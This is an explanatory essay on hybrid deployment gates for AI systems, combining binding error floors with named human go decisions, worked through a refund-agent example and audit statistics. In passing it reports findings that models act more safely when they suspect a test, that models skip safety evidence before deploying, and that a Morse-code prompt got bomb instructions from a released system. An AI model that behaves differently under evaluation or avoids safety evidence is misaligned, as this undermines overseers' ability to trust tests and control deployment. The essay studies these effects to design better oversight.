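# Hybrid deployment gates: fixed no-go criteria combined with judged go decisions

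## What a hybrid gate is and what it decides

A hybrid deployment gate is a decision point that an AI system must pass before an organisation gives it more users, tasks, powers or autonomy. It combines criteria fixed in advance with human judgment. The criteria can block the expansion, but meeting them is not enough to approve it. Named people must judge whether to approve it, and they are accountable for that decision.

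Hybrid gates make sense because companies usually expand an AI system's reach in stages. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release. The US government had asked for the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the model had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's own safety framework. Staying below that threshold did not settle how many people should get the model, or when.

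For agents (AI systems that act through software tools), the steps mostly concern autonomy. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical sequence: the agent first advises, then plans jointly with people, then carries out narrow tasks under review, and finally works more freely within set boundaries. The steps can be small. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. The scientific computing assistant in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) edits files in the user's directories freely but waits for approval before submitting any workflow. Before letting it resubmit a repaired job unattended, for example, its developers would want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

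Each step needs its own decision because the evidence from the previous step comes from conditions where mistakes do less harm. When a person checks every output, a mistake takes that person a few seconds to fix, but without the check it reaches a customer. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates what an agent can do from what the current evidence justifies letting it do, and adds that the second can shrink while the agent stays the same. For example, a severe market disruption may invalidate the assumptions behind a trading agent's permission even though its model, tools and credentials haven't changed.

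### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to draft refunds based on the customer's message and order history, and a member of staff approves or corrects each draft. The shop now wants the agent to issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. Staff would still review larger ones.

A serious error here means paying someone who has no claim, paying into the wrong account, or refusing a refund that the law requires. The firm requires 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. This is much stricter than requiring an observed rate below 1 in 1,000, since one error in 2,000 drafts would meet that standard but not the firm's. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* independent tasks would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. Auditors therefore have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen drafts, as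 the agent wrote them, and find no serious errors.

### Deciding by rule alone, or by committee alone

The firm could base the whole decision on that number. *Soei* (2026) proposes something close to this for coding agents. It sets five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent gets a level for a class of tasks when its scorecard meets that level's requirements, and loses it automatically when a metric worsens past a threshold. These decisions are quick and predictable, and nobody can change them by applying pressure.

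But whoever writes the rule has to foresee everything that matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that capability thresholds used alone may miss how people will use the system after release. Suppose the refund agent passes its audit in the same week that a fraud ring starts trading instructions for fooling it. The audit sample predates the trick, and although the fraud team knows about it, the rule doesn't allow their knowledge to affect the decision.

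A rule that grants approval based on a number gives people a reason to manipulate that number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates as a drawback of risk thresholds. The number can also be misleading even when everyone is honest. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, point out that a low rate of human corrections may come from a competent agent or from reviewers who have stopped checking carefully.

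The firm could instead drop the fixed criteria and have its managers consider everything and decide together. They can take the fraud ring into account, but they find it hard to say no. Robert Cooper, a management scholar at McMaster University in Canada, writes that in many of the firms he and his colleagues investigated, nobody intended to kill a project once it was under way, and the gate meetings amounted to progress updates. He blames company politics, executive pressure, money already spent and the team's enthusiasm. This is an experienced observer's account of ordinary product development. It gives no count of firms and does not test anything about AI. Still, the refund project would face the same pressures as soon as someone had written the expected savings into next year's budget.

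A committee without fixed criteria can also decide what counts as acceptable after it has seen the result. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting thresholds in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

A fixed rule can let too much through because it doesn't cover what its writers left out, and a committee can do the same because refusing is unpleasant. A hybrid gate therefore allows deployment only if the system meets a fixed standard and a person is persuaded that it should be deployed.

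### The parts, in the order in which they act

An *expansion* is any step that gives an AI system more users, tasks, powers or autonomy, including its first release. The *gate* is the decision point that an expansion must pass before it goes ahead.

A hybrid gate first applies a *floor*, which is a criterion fixed in advance. Failing to meet it blocks an expansion, but meeting it does not approve one. For the refund agent, the floor is the 95% standard. The floor is *binding*, meaning that nobody, including the chief executive, may set it aside at the moment of decision. If the auditors find too many serious errors, the agent keeps drafting, and the only thing to discuss that day is how to improve it.

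*Indicators* are measures that serve as warnings against an expansion, but people may override them for stated reasons. The refund firm has two. The first is triggered when staff correct more than 3% of the agent's drafts in a month. The second is triggered when accounts less than 30 days old make more than 10% of the refund claims, since a wave of new accounts can be a sign of fraud. Neither should block an expansion automatically, because staff may just be rewriting the greetings, and a holiday sale may have brought in many honest new customers.

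Once the agent has met the floor, it still needs a *judged go decision*, in which named people weigh all the evidence and decide whether to approve it. In this firm the head of customer service makes that decision, and their name goes on the record. Much of the decision concerns *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If the agent will issue 50,000 refunds a year and makes a serious error in just under 1 in 1,000, the firm should expect up to 50 serious errors a year. At $200 each, wrong payments would cost at most $10,000, which the firm may accept in return for faster service. But this estimate assumes that errors are independent and continue at the old rate. A fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again, so the head of customer service has to judge how likely that is and how quickly anyone would notice.

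A decision-maker who goes ahead while an indicator is warning is making an *override* and must record the reasons in a *written rationale*. "We are comfortable with the trend" would not qualify as a rationale, but "New accounts made 14% of claims because of the November sale; the fraud team checked 200 of them and found nothing unusual" would.

The expansion then needs *independent sign-off*, which is approval from someone outside the control of the people who want it. The firm gives this job to an internal auditor who reports to the board and whose pay and promotion the head of customer service cannot influence. The auditor checks that the sample measured what the floor requires, reads any rationale, and then approves the expansion or stops it.

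Once the agent begins to issue refunds, it is subject to a *rollback trigger*, a condition fixed in advance that reverses or pauses an expansion already made. Auditors keep checking the refunds, and if they confirm three serious errors within any 1,000, the agent goes back to drafting that same day. The trigger is also binding, so no meeting has to approve the rollback. The agent must pass the whole gate again before it can resume issuing refunds.

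The gate as a whole defends against *sliding*, the gradual weakening of a standard through exceptions, reinterpretation or changes in how it is measured. In the refund firm, sliding might start with a reasonable-sounding proposal to stop counting wrong payments that the firm later recovered.

Weber and Taneja have published a similar design. For each skill, their agent moves from observing to producing isolated drafts, then to drafts that a person endorses, and finally to autonomous work. After the entry step, each promotion requires that people correct the agent less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier, and that the correction rate be below a fixed ceiling. Where a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must also meet that standard. A person must then authorise the promotion on the record. Demotion is automatic. The promotion rule requires neither an independent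 reviewer nor written reasons. Their pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge, examined how the system recovers when output quality drifts, so it provides little evidence on whether the promotion rule picks the right agents.

That promotion rule also means that an agent that has needed no corrections for months can never move up, whatever its supervisors think of it, because the rule requires a lower correction rate than before and the rate can't fall below zero. A badly drafted floor can produce this kind of result, and if the floor is binding, nobody can override it when the decision is made.

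### An older relative, and some designs that look similar

The split between criteria that block and criteria that people weigh is older than AI agents. *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) divided product development into stages, with a gate before each, and gave the gates two kinds of criteria. Failing any *must-meet* criterion, such as fit with the company's strategy, ends the project. Gatekeepers score the project on *should-meet* criteria, which describe desirable qualities. Cooper's 2008 restatement kept both kinds, using knock-out questions to reject unsuitable projects quickly and points to rank the rest.

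A must-meet criterion works like a floor. The should-meet criteria resemble a judged go decision less closely, because their points are added up and the total can determine the outcome. Cooper's method also has something similar to the rollback trigger. Between gates, a project leader has to raise a "red flag" when, for example, expected sales drop or the team hits a technical roadblock, and senior managers may then hold an emergency gate meeting. The refund agent's trigger goes further, because the agent loses its powers before anyone meets.

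A firm that dropped the must-meet criteria and kept the points would have a weighted scorecard. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) lists six typical scorecard items, including strategic fit, market attractiveness, technical feasibility and the balance of risk and reward. An example in another of Cooper's articles sets the pass mark at 65 points out of 100. Adding up points is reasonable for choosing products, because a large market can make up for difficult engineering. But if the refund firm awarded up to 20 points each for savings, speed, staff support, technical readiness and payment safety, an agent that scored 20, 18, 17, 15 and 2 would pass with 72 points, even though the firm had rated its payments as close to unsafe.

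A checklist does not have this fault, since every item must be completed, but its weakness is that completing the list is enough for approval. Once the audit is complete, the staff are trained and the lawyers have updated the terms of service, the expansion goes ahead because no item remains. Cooper similarly distinguishes "readiness check" questions, which confirm that people have finished their tasks, from tough criteria for whether the project deserves the investment. In a hybrid gate, a complete list only sends the case to the decision-maker, who then judges whether to go ahead.

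| Design | The agent misses the error limit but does well on everything else | The agent meets every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid gate | The expansion stops | Named people decide |
| Weighted scorecard | The expansion goes ahead if the total is high enough | The expansion goes ahead |
| Checklist | The expansion stops | The expansion goes ahead |
| Advisory threshold | People discuss it and may go ahead | Nothing prompts a discussion |

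The advisory threshold in the last row is common in AI policy. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as indicating when a model's potential risks "warrant deeper inspection" and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues describe thresholds that require a company to notify its board or run further tests, without a clear "no-go". In a hybrid gate, such a threshold would be an indicator.

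They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of the risk from advanced AI are still highly unreliable. How much power a criterion should have depends a great deal on how well people can measure it, so this objection is fair against a floor on, for instance, the probability that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It is much weaker against the refund floor, which is based on errors that auditors can count.

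AI developers' safety frameworks combine capability thresholds, which mark abilities that would pose severe risk without new safeguards, with human judgment about whether the safeguards are good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve frameworks, of which nine contain capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Someone at the company has to interpret phrases such as OpenAI's requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized".

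## Why a fixed criterion should be able to block but not approve

The refund agent's floor can keep it drafting indefinitely, but no audit result is enough to promote it. This asymmetry rests on three premises: approving an unsafe expansion does more harm than blocking a safe one, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, and the people who decide are tempted to go ahead. Each premise has exceptions, which affect where a floor belongs.

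### When delay is the costlier error

Wrongly approving the refund agent would do more harm than wrongly refusing it. If the firm wrongly refuses it, staff keep approving drafts for another month or two and the team applies again. If the firm wrongly approves it, fraudsters may take thousands of dollars before anyone notices, and the firm probably won't get the money back.

Delay can do more harm than this. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), a study of computer aids for breast screening, cites estimates that initial screening misses 20–40% of cancers. Suppose a region misses 300 cancers a year and a new AI tool would catch 60 of them. For each month of delay, five women with cancer go home with an all-clear. If a committee holds the tool back for a year because of a fault that would have harmed ten patients, it makes a worse mistake than approving the tool would have been,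 and later approval doesn't help the women whose cancers the tool would have caught that year.

A floor can cause this kind of mistake if it counts one type of error and ignores the harm of carrying on as before. In an experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid that flagged events. The aid failed to flag 6 of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. A floor that forbade any rise in such misses would have blocked the aid, even though students with it responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 of the 100, against 83.68 for the others).

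People have made a similar complaint about safety rules in other industries. Many of these rules require a company to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues note that critics say this principle causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

So the first premise is true of only some expansions, and a firm has to check it case by case. It usually holds when an adversary can exploit the new power or when the damage is hard to undo. It often fails when the AI system would replace a process that is already hurting people. The hospital could still have a floor, but a sensible one would compare radiologists using the tool with radiologists working alone.

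### What a pass and a fail each show

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of exceptions, such as a function that accepts only a limited set of inputs, where a tester can try them all. But nobody can try every message a customer might send to a refund agent.

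*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out that an AI system has a given harmful capability. It gives the example of a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release.

A pass also applies only to the conditions tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once it has stronger tools or different users. This is a particular problem for gates, because expanding a deployment brings new tools and new users.

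The system may behave differently because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models increasingly recognise certain tasks as evaluations and act differently than they would in similar real tasks. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, checked the models' visible reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash seemed to suspect one, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes, compared with 39% of the others. Two other models differed in the same direction.

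This is weak evidence that suspicion causes good behaviour. The scenarios that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, where refusing might be the correct answer, and then poured the chemical anyway. Still, if models do behave better when they suspect a test, a pass is weaker evidence of safety, while a failure remains just as strong evidence of a problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators restrict their safety claims when a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment may diverge.

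A failed test isn't proof of danger either, since the test may be faulty or the sample unlucky. Suppose that firms propose 10,000 expansions, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and that the floor stops 70% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. It stops 700 unsafe expansions and 450 safe ones, so 39% of the expansions it stops are safe. Of the 8,850 that pass, only 300, or 3.4%, are unsafe. In this example, someone who infers "safe" from a pass will be right far more often than someone who infers "unsafe" from a fail.

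But this is mostly because 90% of the expansions were safe to begin with. The test's contribution is how much it changes the odds. An unsafe expansion is 14 times as likely to fail as a safe one (70% against 5%), so a fail multiplies the odds of danger by 14. A safe expansion is only about three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (95% against 30%), so a pass divides the odds of danger by about three. A fail is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, consistent with the premise.

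That depends on the test, though. Suppose a test stops 95% of unsafe expansions but also 40% of safe ones. A fail multiplies the odds that an expansion is unsafe by only 2.4, while a pass divides them by 12, so a pass is much stronger evidence than a fail. A floor should be a test that safe systems rarely fail, and this one would block thousands of safe expansions, though it could still be a useful indicator.

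### A rule for someone who is tempted but well informed

The third premise is that those who decide want to go ahead. Cooper's account of gate meetings that never killed a project supports this, at least for ordinary products. Handing the decision to an AI model would not obviously help. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), models made deployment decisions and could choose whether to look up safety evidence. They avoided it mainly when it was a nuisance to retrieve or when it explicitly threatened the payoff from deploying.

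Taking the decision away from managers altogether would remove the temptation, but the firm would lose the use of what they know that no rule covers, such as the fraud team's latest findings. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out the best rule for a person facing this trade-off, using saving as its example.

A person has a fixed income to divide between spending now, *c*, and savings, *k*. When the time comes to choose, they learn how badly they need money now. Call this need θ. Nobody else can observe it. Looking ahead, the person wants their later choice to maximise

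θU(*c*) + W(*k*),

where U and W give the value of spending and of savings. When they actually choose, they maximise

θU(*c*) + βW(*k*).

Here β is less than 1, so the person gives savings less weight than they should, and a smaller β means a stronger temptation. The person can remove options in advance but cannot attach payments or fines to them. Which options should they remove?

Dividing the second expression by β shows that a tempted person with need θ makes the same choice as an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose that needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and that β is 0.8. Someone whose need is 1.1 then chooses like an untempted person whose need is 1.375. Some people do have that need, so an outsider can't tell whether the choice is justified. But someone whose need is 1.3 chooses as if it were 1.625, which is higher than anyone's need. The same is true of everyone whose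 need exceeds 1.2, so there is no benefit in letting these people choose how far to overspend.

A minimum level of savings deals with them. Amador and colleagues prove that such a minimum is always part of the best rule in their model, and that it should also bind some people below 1.2. The best cut-off is the need θ at which θ/β equals the average need of everyone at or above θ. Here the cut-off is 1, because 1/0.8 = 1.25, the average of needs between 1 and 1.5. The minimum therefore binds half the time and otherwise leaves the person free to choose. With a weaker temptation, β = 0.9, it would bind only about 27% of the time.

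A minimum savings rule blocks spending that is better explained by temptation than by need. People can still save more than the minimum, and those who have little need for money now will. In a deployment gate, the margin of safety corresponds to savings, and launching early corresponds to spending now. A fixed minimum margin excludes the least safe options and leaves the choice among the rest to people who know the case.

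Amador and colleagues show that the mathematics also applies to externalities, where people undervalue something that benefits others. This version may fit AI developers better than the one about saving, because much of the harm from expanding too early falls on outsiders.

The result needs several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for AI:

- **The direction of the temptation is known.** A hospital committee that gets the blame for accidents but never for delays may be tempted to refuse. The same reasoning would then recommend a limit on its caution.
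- **Nobody can check the private information.** If an outsider could verify the manager's reasons cheaply, the rule could allow exceptions for good ones, which Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, analyse.
- **Needs have an upper limit.** For some distributions without one, complete freedom is best. A firm would be in that position if there were no limit to how much good an early launch might do.
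- **Extreme needs do not become rare too abruptly.** A minimum is then the whole of the best rule. With β at 0.8, a 1% rise in need must never make that need more than 6% less common. If this condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, for example one that also removes some options above the minimum.

The model also assumes that everyone can observe how much the person saved, but an audit only estimates how safe an agent is. So the theorem gives a reason to combine a minimum with discretion, but it can't show that a particular test is good enough to serve as the minimum.

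### What happens when both must agree

To the example of 10,000 proposed expansions, we now add a judge who approves 20% of unsafe expansions and 90% of safe ones. We assume for now that the judge's mistakes are independent of the floor's. If both must approve, an unsafe expansion gets through with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and a safe one with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If either can approve, an unsafe expansion is stopped only when both reject it, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

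| Who can approve | Unsafe expansions approved (of 1,000) | Safe expansions blocked (of 9,000) | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 200 | 900 (10%) | 2.4% |
| Floor alone | 300 | 450 (5%) | 3.4% |
| Both must agree | 60 | 1,305 (14.5%) | 0.8% |
| Either may approve | 440 | 45 (0.5%) | 4.7% |

Letting either the criterion or the judge approve an expansion produces the worst safety record, because each unsafe expansion has two chances to get through. Requiring both to approve cuts the unsafe share to a third of what it is with the judge alone.

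The floor blocks 405 more safe expansions than the judge alone, which is the most serious objection to binding floors. It also prevents 140 unsafe approvals, so it is worth having if an unsafe approval does more than about 2.9 times (405/140) as much harm as blocking a safe expansion. A fraudulent payout scheme could easily meet that condition. The cancer tool might not, in which case the hospital would do better to treat the criterion as an indicator.

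A team whose safe expansion is refused can apply again without changing anything, so a wrong refusal does less harm. But retries also give unsafe expansions more chances to pass. If attempts are independent, an unsafe expansion that passes 30% of the time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A new attempt should therefore require a change to the system or a larger sample.

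Whether approval should require both of two decision-makers or only one is an old problem in economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways of organising fallible decision-makers. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if a lower and a higher bureau both accept it. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one firm rejects goes to another, which may accept it.

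The two systems treat a project identically when the reviewers agree. They differ only on mixed reviews, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects. Suppose a share *a* of projects are good. A good project gains *z*₁ and a bad one loses *z*₂, and each reviewer accepts good projects with probability *p*₁ and bad ones with probability *p*₂. The polyarchy's advantage per project is then

2[*a* *z*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *a*) *z*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

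which is the expected profit from projects with mixed reviews. If it is negative, both reviewers should have to agree.

Sah and Stiglitz assume two equally good reviewers, but their reasoning also applies to a floor and a judge, which make different mistakes. Of the 10,000 expansions, the floor and the judge disagree on 1,260 safe ones and 380 unsafe ones. Requiring both to approve is better if an unsafe approval does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked expansion. If the two errors are equally harmful, the firm should accept any expansion that either one approves. The case for asymmetry therefore depends heavily on the first premise.

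### When the judge trusts the pass

These figures assume that the judge is as careful about expansions that have passed a floor as about any others. Suppose instead that the judge becomes less careful after seeing a pass, and approves 60% of the unsafe expansions that reach this stage. The gate now lets through 180 of them instead of 60, and the unsafe share of approvals rises to 2.3%, almost the same as with no floor. The floor then prevents only 20 unsafe approvals, while the firm still blocks 405 more safe expansions than the judge would have blocked alone. The floor is therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe approval is at least about 20 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked expansion. If the judge approved more than two-thirds of the unsafe expansions that pass the floor, the firm would approve more unsafe expansions than it would with no floor.

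Sah and Stiglitz found a version of this effect without assuming that anyone is careless. When reviewers choose how strict to be so as to maximise expected profit, those in a hierarchy are less strict than those in a polyarchy, because lower reviewers know that someone will check their decisions and higher reviewers know that someone has already checked the projects they receive. A hierarchy therefore does not necessarily reject more bad projects. If reviewers' strictness is fixed, a better mix of projects favours the polyarchy, but in an example where reviewers adjust their strictness, the hierarchy earns more when good projects are the majority. The paper therefore does not prove in general that two approvals are better than one.

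A binding floor has an advantage over a second human reviewer because its standard doesn't relax when a judge will review the case afterwards. The judge may still be more lenient with a case that has passed the floor. Some leniency is reasonable, since a pass reduces the chance of danger from 10% to 3.4%, but it becomes a problem if the judge stops examining the case.

Experiments suggest people do this readily. Students in Skitka's study knew that the aid could miss events and that their own gauges were always accurate. They even underestimated the aid, guessing it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%. They still missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students who had no aid.

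Expertise helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Their error rate roughly tripled, which makes the judge's increase from 20% to 60% in the example above more plausible. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the AI was simulated and reading a scan takes far less time than deciding on a deployment.

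How a firm reports the result of a fixed criterion may matter. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments in which students without medical training looked for rare cancers in mammograms, helped by computer messages that were right two-thirds of the time. In two experiments, the computer only warned of possible cancers. In the other two, it also labeled the remaining images as having no cancer or being unlikely to have one. Students relied too much on the computer in both designs, but they missed fewer cancers when it gave only warnings and worded them definitely ("present", not "likely"). A firm can apply this by sending the judge the evidence without a certificate that calls the system safe.

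The judge also needs information that the floor doesn't use. Sah and Stiglitz's basic calculation, like the table above, treats the reviewers' errors as independent. If the head of customer service reads only the audit report, they will probably miss the same unsafe agents the auditors missed, however carefully they read it.

### Should criteria approve routine steps?

A firm that uses many agents may face thousands of small expansions a year, such as adding a product category or raising a refund limit by $10, and it can undo most of them in minutes. Requiring a person to approve each one looks wasteful and might even make the firm less safe, because someone who sees hundreds of harmless requests will stop reading them and may miss a dangerous one.

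When a mistake costs $100 and lasts an hour, having a judge review every expansion that passes the floor costs more than it saves. The floor alone lets through 300 unsafe expansions. A careful judge reduces that to 60, but has to review all 8,850 that pass. If each review takes an hour of staff time at $50, the firm spends $442,500 to prevent 240 unsafe expansions, or about $1,800 each. The judge also blocks 855 safe expansions that the floor had let through. If the judge has begun to trust the floor's passes, reviews prevent only 120 unsafe expansions and the cost doubles to about $3,700 each.

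Industries with much higher stakes also use numerical thresholds to decide some questions. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", while a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

This is a good argument, but somebody has to judge whether a change is "routine" and "reversible". The firm can restore the old refund limit in a minute, but it can't recover money from a thief who has closed the account. It also has to notice the problem before it can reverse anything. Fifty increases of 5% each would raise a $200 limit to nearly $2,300 without any single step looking important. An automatic approval rule would also give teams a reason to split a large expansion into small ones.

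The firm can deal with this by having people approve a class of steps in advance. For example, the head of customer service could let the limit rise automatically by up to $10 a month, to a maximum of $250, as long as the agent keeps meeting its floor and no rollback trigger fires. The auditor would sign off on the whole arrangement once. Steps within those limits would need no further meeting, and the first step beyond them would go back through the gate.

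Ordinary permissions already work like this. Once the head of customer service has let the agent pay small refunds, the agent doesn't need separate approval for each one. Routine steps can be decided by the criteria alone, provided that a named person has judged how far those steps may go.

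## How to set a no-go floor and keep it fixed

Two managers who both accept a limit of "fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 tasks" can still disagree about whether the refund agent has met it. They might disagree about whether to count a wrong payment that the firm got back the next day, or whether the audit should include the week of the November sale, which one of them considers unusual. If they settle these questions after the auditors report, whoever wants the expansion can argue for the answers that produce a pass. AI developers have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's list of open questions for their safety frameworks includes how to determine that a threshold has been crossed.

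### What to settle before the audit

The refund firm needs at least seven answers in writing before anyone checks a draft.

| What to settle | The refund firm's answer |
|---|---|
| The quantity | Serious errors per task, including wrong payments that the firm later recovers |
| The test | Two auditors separately check each draft against order and bank records, and a third settles disagreements |
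| The sample | 2,995 drafts, chosen at random from recent claims of up to $200, all by the version the firm wants to expand |
| Who measures | The internal auditor's staff; the agent's developers neither choose the drafts nor see the running count |
| Missing or ambiguous data | A draft that the auditors cannot settle within ten days counts as a serious error |
| Retests | Allowed, with new drafts and a larger sample each time |
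| Changes to any of these | Only the board's risk committee may make them, never while an application is pending |

Drug regulators ask for similar detail. The US FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), issued for an international group of regulators and drug companies, covers trials whose plans allow changes while they are running, such as dropping one of two doses. Before the trial starts, the company has to specify when it will look at the results, what it may change in response, by what rule, and how it will analyse the data.

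Some of these answers change what a pass means. If the auditors catch only 80% of serious errors, finding none in 2,995 drafts shows only that the errors they can catch are rarer than 1 in 1,000. The true rate might be as high as 1 in 800. They would need 3,744 clean drafts to support the original claim.

The mix of claims in the sample matters just as much. If a tenth of claims come from new accounts, the audit includes only about 300 new-account claims, and 300 clean drafts show only that the error rate for new accounts is below 1 in 100. That may be fine while new accounts remain a tenth of the business. If fraudsters start opening accounts in bulk, the overall error rate could rise far above the floor even if the agent doesn't change. The firm could set a separate floor for new accounts or leave them out of the expansion.

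The rule on missing data is strict because dropping unsettled drafts is risky. Hard cases are the most likely to lack clear records. If the auditors dropped 30 drafts and one in ten contained a serious error, those three errors alone would give the agent a serious-error rate of about 1 in 1,000. Dropping unsettled drafts would also give the team a reason to keep poor records.

The developers shouldn't see the running count because they might act on it. A team that knows the audit has reached 2,900 clean drafts has a reason to send difficult claims straight to staff for the next few days. The FDA's draft similarly recommends withholding accumulating results from the company, the investigators and the participants, because people who know how a trial is going may change their behaviour in ways that nobody can predict or correct for afterwards.

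### How strict the number really is

The zero-error audit passes an agent with a true serious-error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 only 5% of the time, as the firm intended, but it also fails many good agents. An agent that makes 2 serious errors in 10,000 tasks has one-fifth of the error rate set by the floor, yet its chance of completing 2,995 drafts without a serious error is 0.9998²⁹⁹⁵, or about 55%. An agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 58,000 to pass 95% of the time.

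A team that reads the floor as "get below 1 in 1,000" will therefore be badly surprised. The firm could respond by loosening the floor, but it can help good agents without helping bad ones if it checks more drafts and allows a few errors. If the audit covers *n* drafts and allows *k* errors, an agent with true error rate *p* passes with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

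For each *k*, the table gives the smallest *n* at which an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 passes at most 5% of the time.

| Serious errors allowed | Drafts needed | Passes at 1 in 1,000 | Passes at 2 in 10,000 | Passes at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 5% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 5% | 93% | 99% |

The audit in the last row allows three wrong payments, but an agent that makes 1 wrong payment in 1,000 is just as likely to fail it as to fail the audit in the first row. At 50,000 refunds a year, the agent writes the 2,995 drafts for the first audit in about three weeks and the 7,752 for the last in about eight. If each check takes three minutes of staff time at $50 an hour, the larger audit costs about $12,000 more. The firm should probably pay this, because if a floor fails good agents almost half the time,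 managers will learn that a fail means little and look for ways around it. The larger audit also leaves room for a missing file or two.

All these figures assume that errors are independent. If the agent misreads one bank's account numbers, it will do so for every customer of that bank, and a sample with few of those customers may miss the problem.

Sample size also limits how strict a tested floor can be. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Demonstrating this by flying would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Aviation regulators can still use figures like this because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers lack historical data and may face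 new kinds of failure.

So if the refund firm worries that the agent might one day empty its bank account, it needs a floor on something it can check directly, because auditing drafts won't help. For example, the floor could require that the agent's credentials not permit any payment above $200.

### What retests do to the error rate

Suppose the firm keeps the zero-error audit and allows five attempts. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The auditors would still report 95% confidence for the attempt that passed.

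The way auditors count drafts can also amount to retesting. If the firm requires 2,995 clean drafts in a row and restarts the count after each error, every agent passes eventually. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 19,000 drafts on average to pass, and this firm produces that many in less than five months.

Or suppose the auditors find one error in 2,995 drafts, and somebody suggests continuing to 4,742, where the table allows one. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass either plan alone only 5% of the time, but it passes 7.6% of the time if it gets both chances. This problem is worse in clinical trials. According to the FDA's draft, a company that changes a trial's size because of the treatment effect seen so far, and then analyses the data in the usual way, can more than double the chance of a false positive.

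A good agent may fail through bad luck, so banning retests would be too strict. The firm can allow any number of attempts if it makes each one harder. It divides the 5% among the attempts, allotting half to the first, half of what remains to the second, and so on. With no errors allowed, the first attempt needs 3,688 drafts, the second 4,380, and each further attempt about 693 more than the last. However often the team tries, an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has less than a 5% chance of ever passing.

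The budget should also cover repaired versions of the agent. A repair justifies a new attempt but doesn't guarantee improvement. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad versions, a team that submits 20 bad versions can expect one to pass on average.

### Binding and non-binding floors

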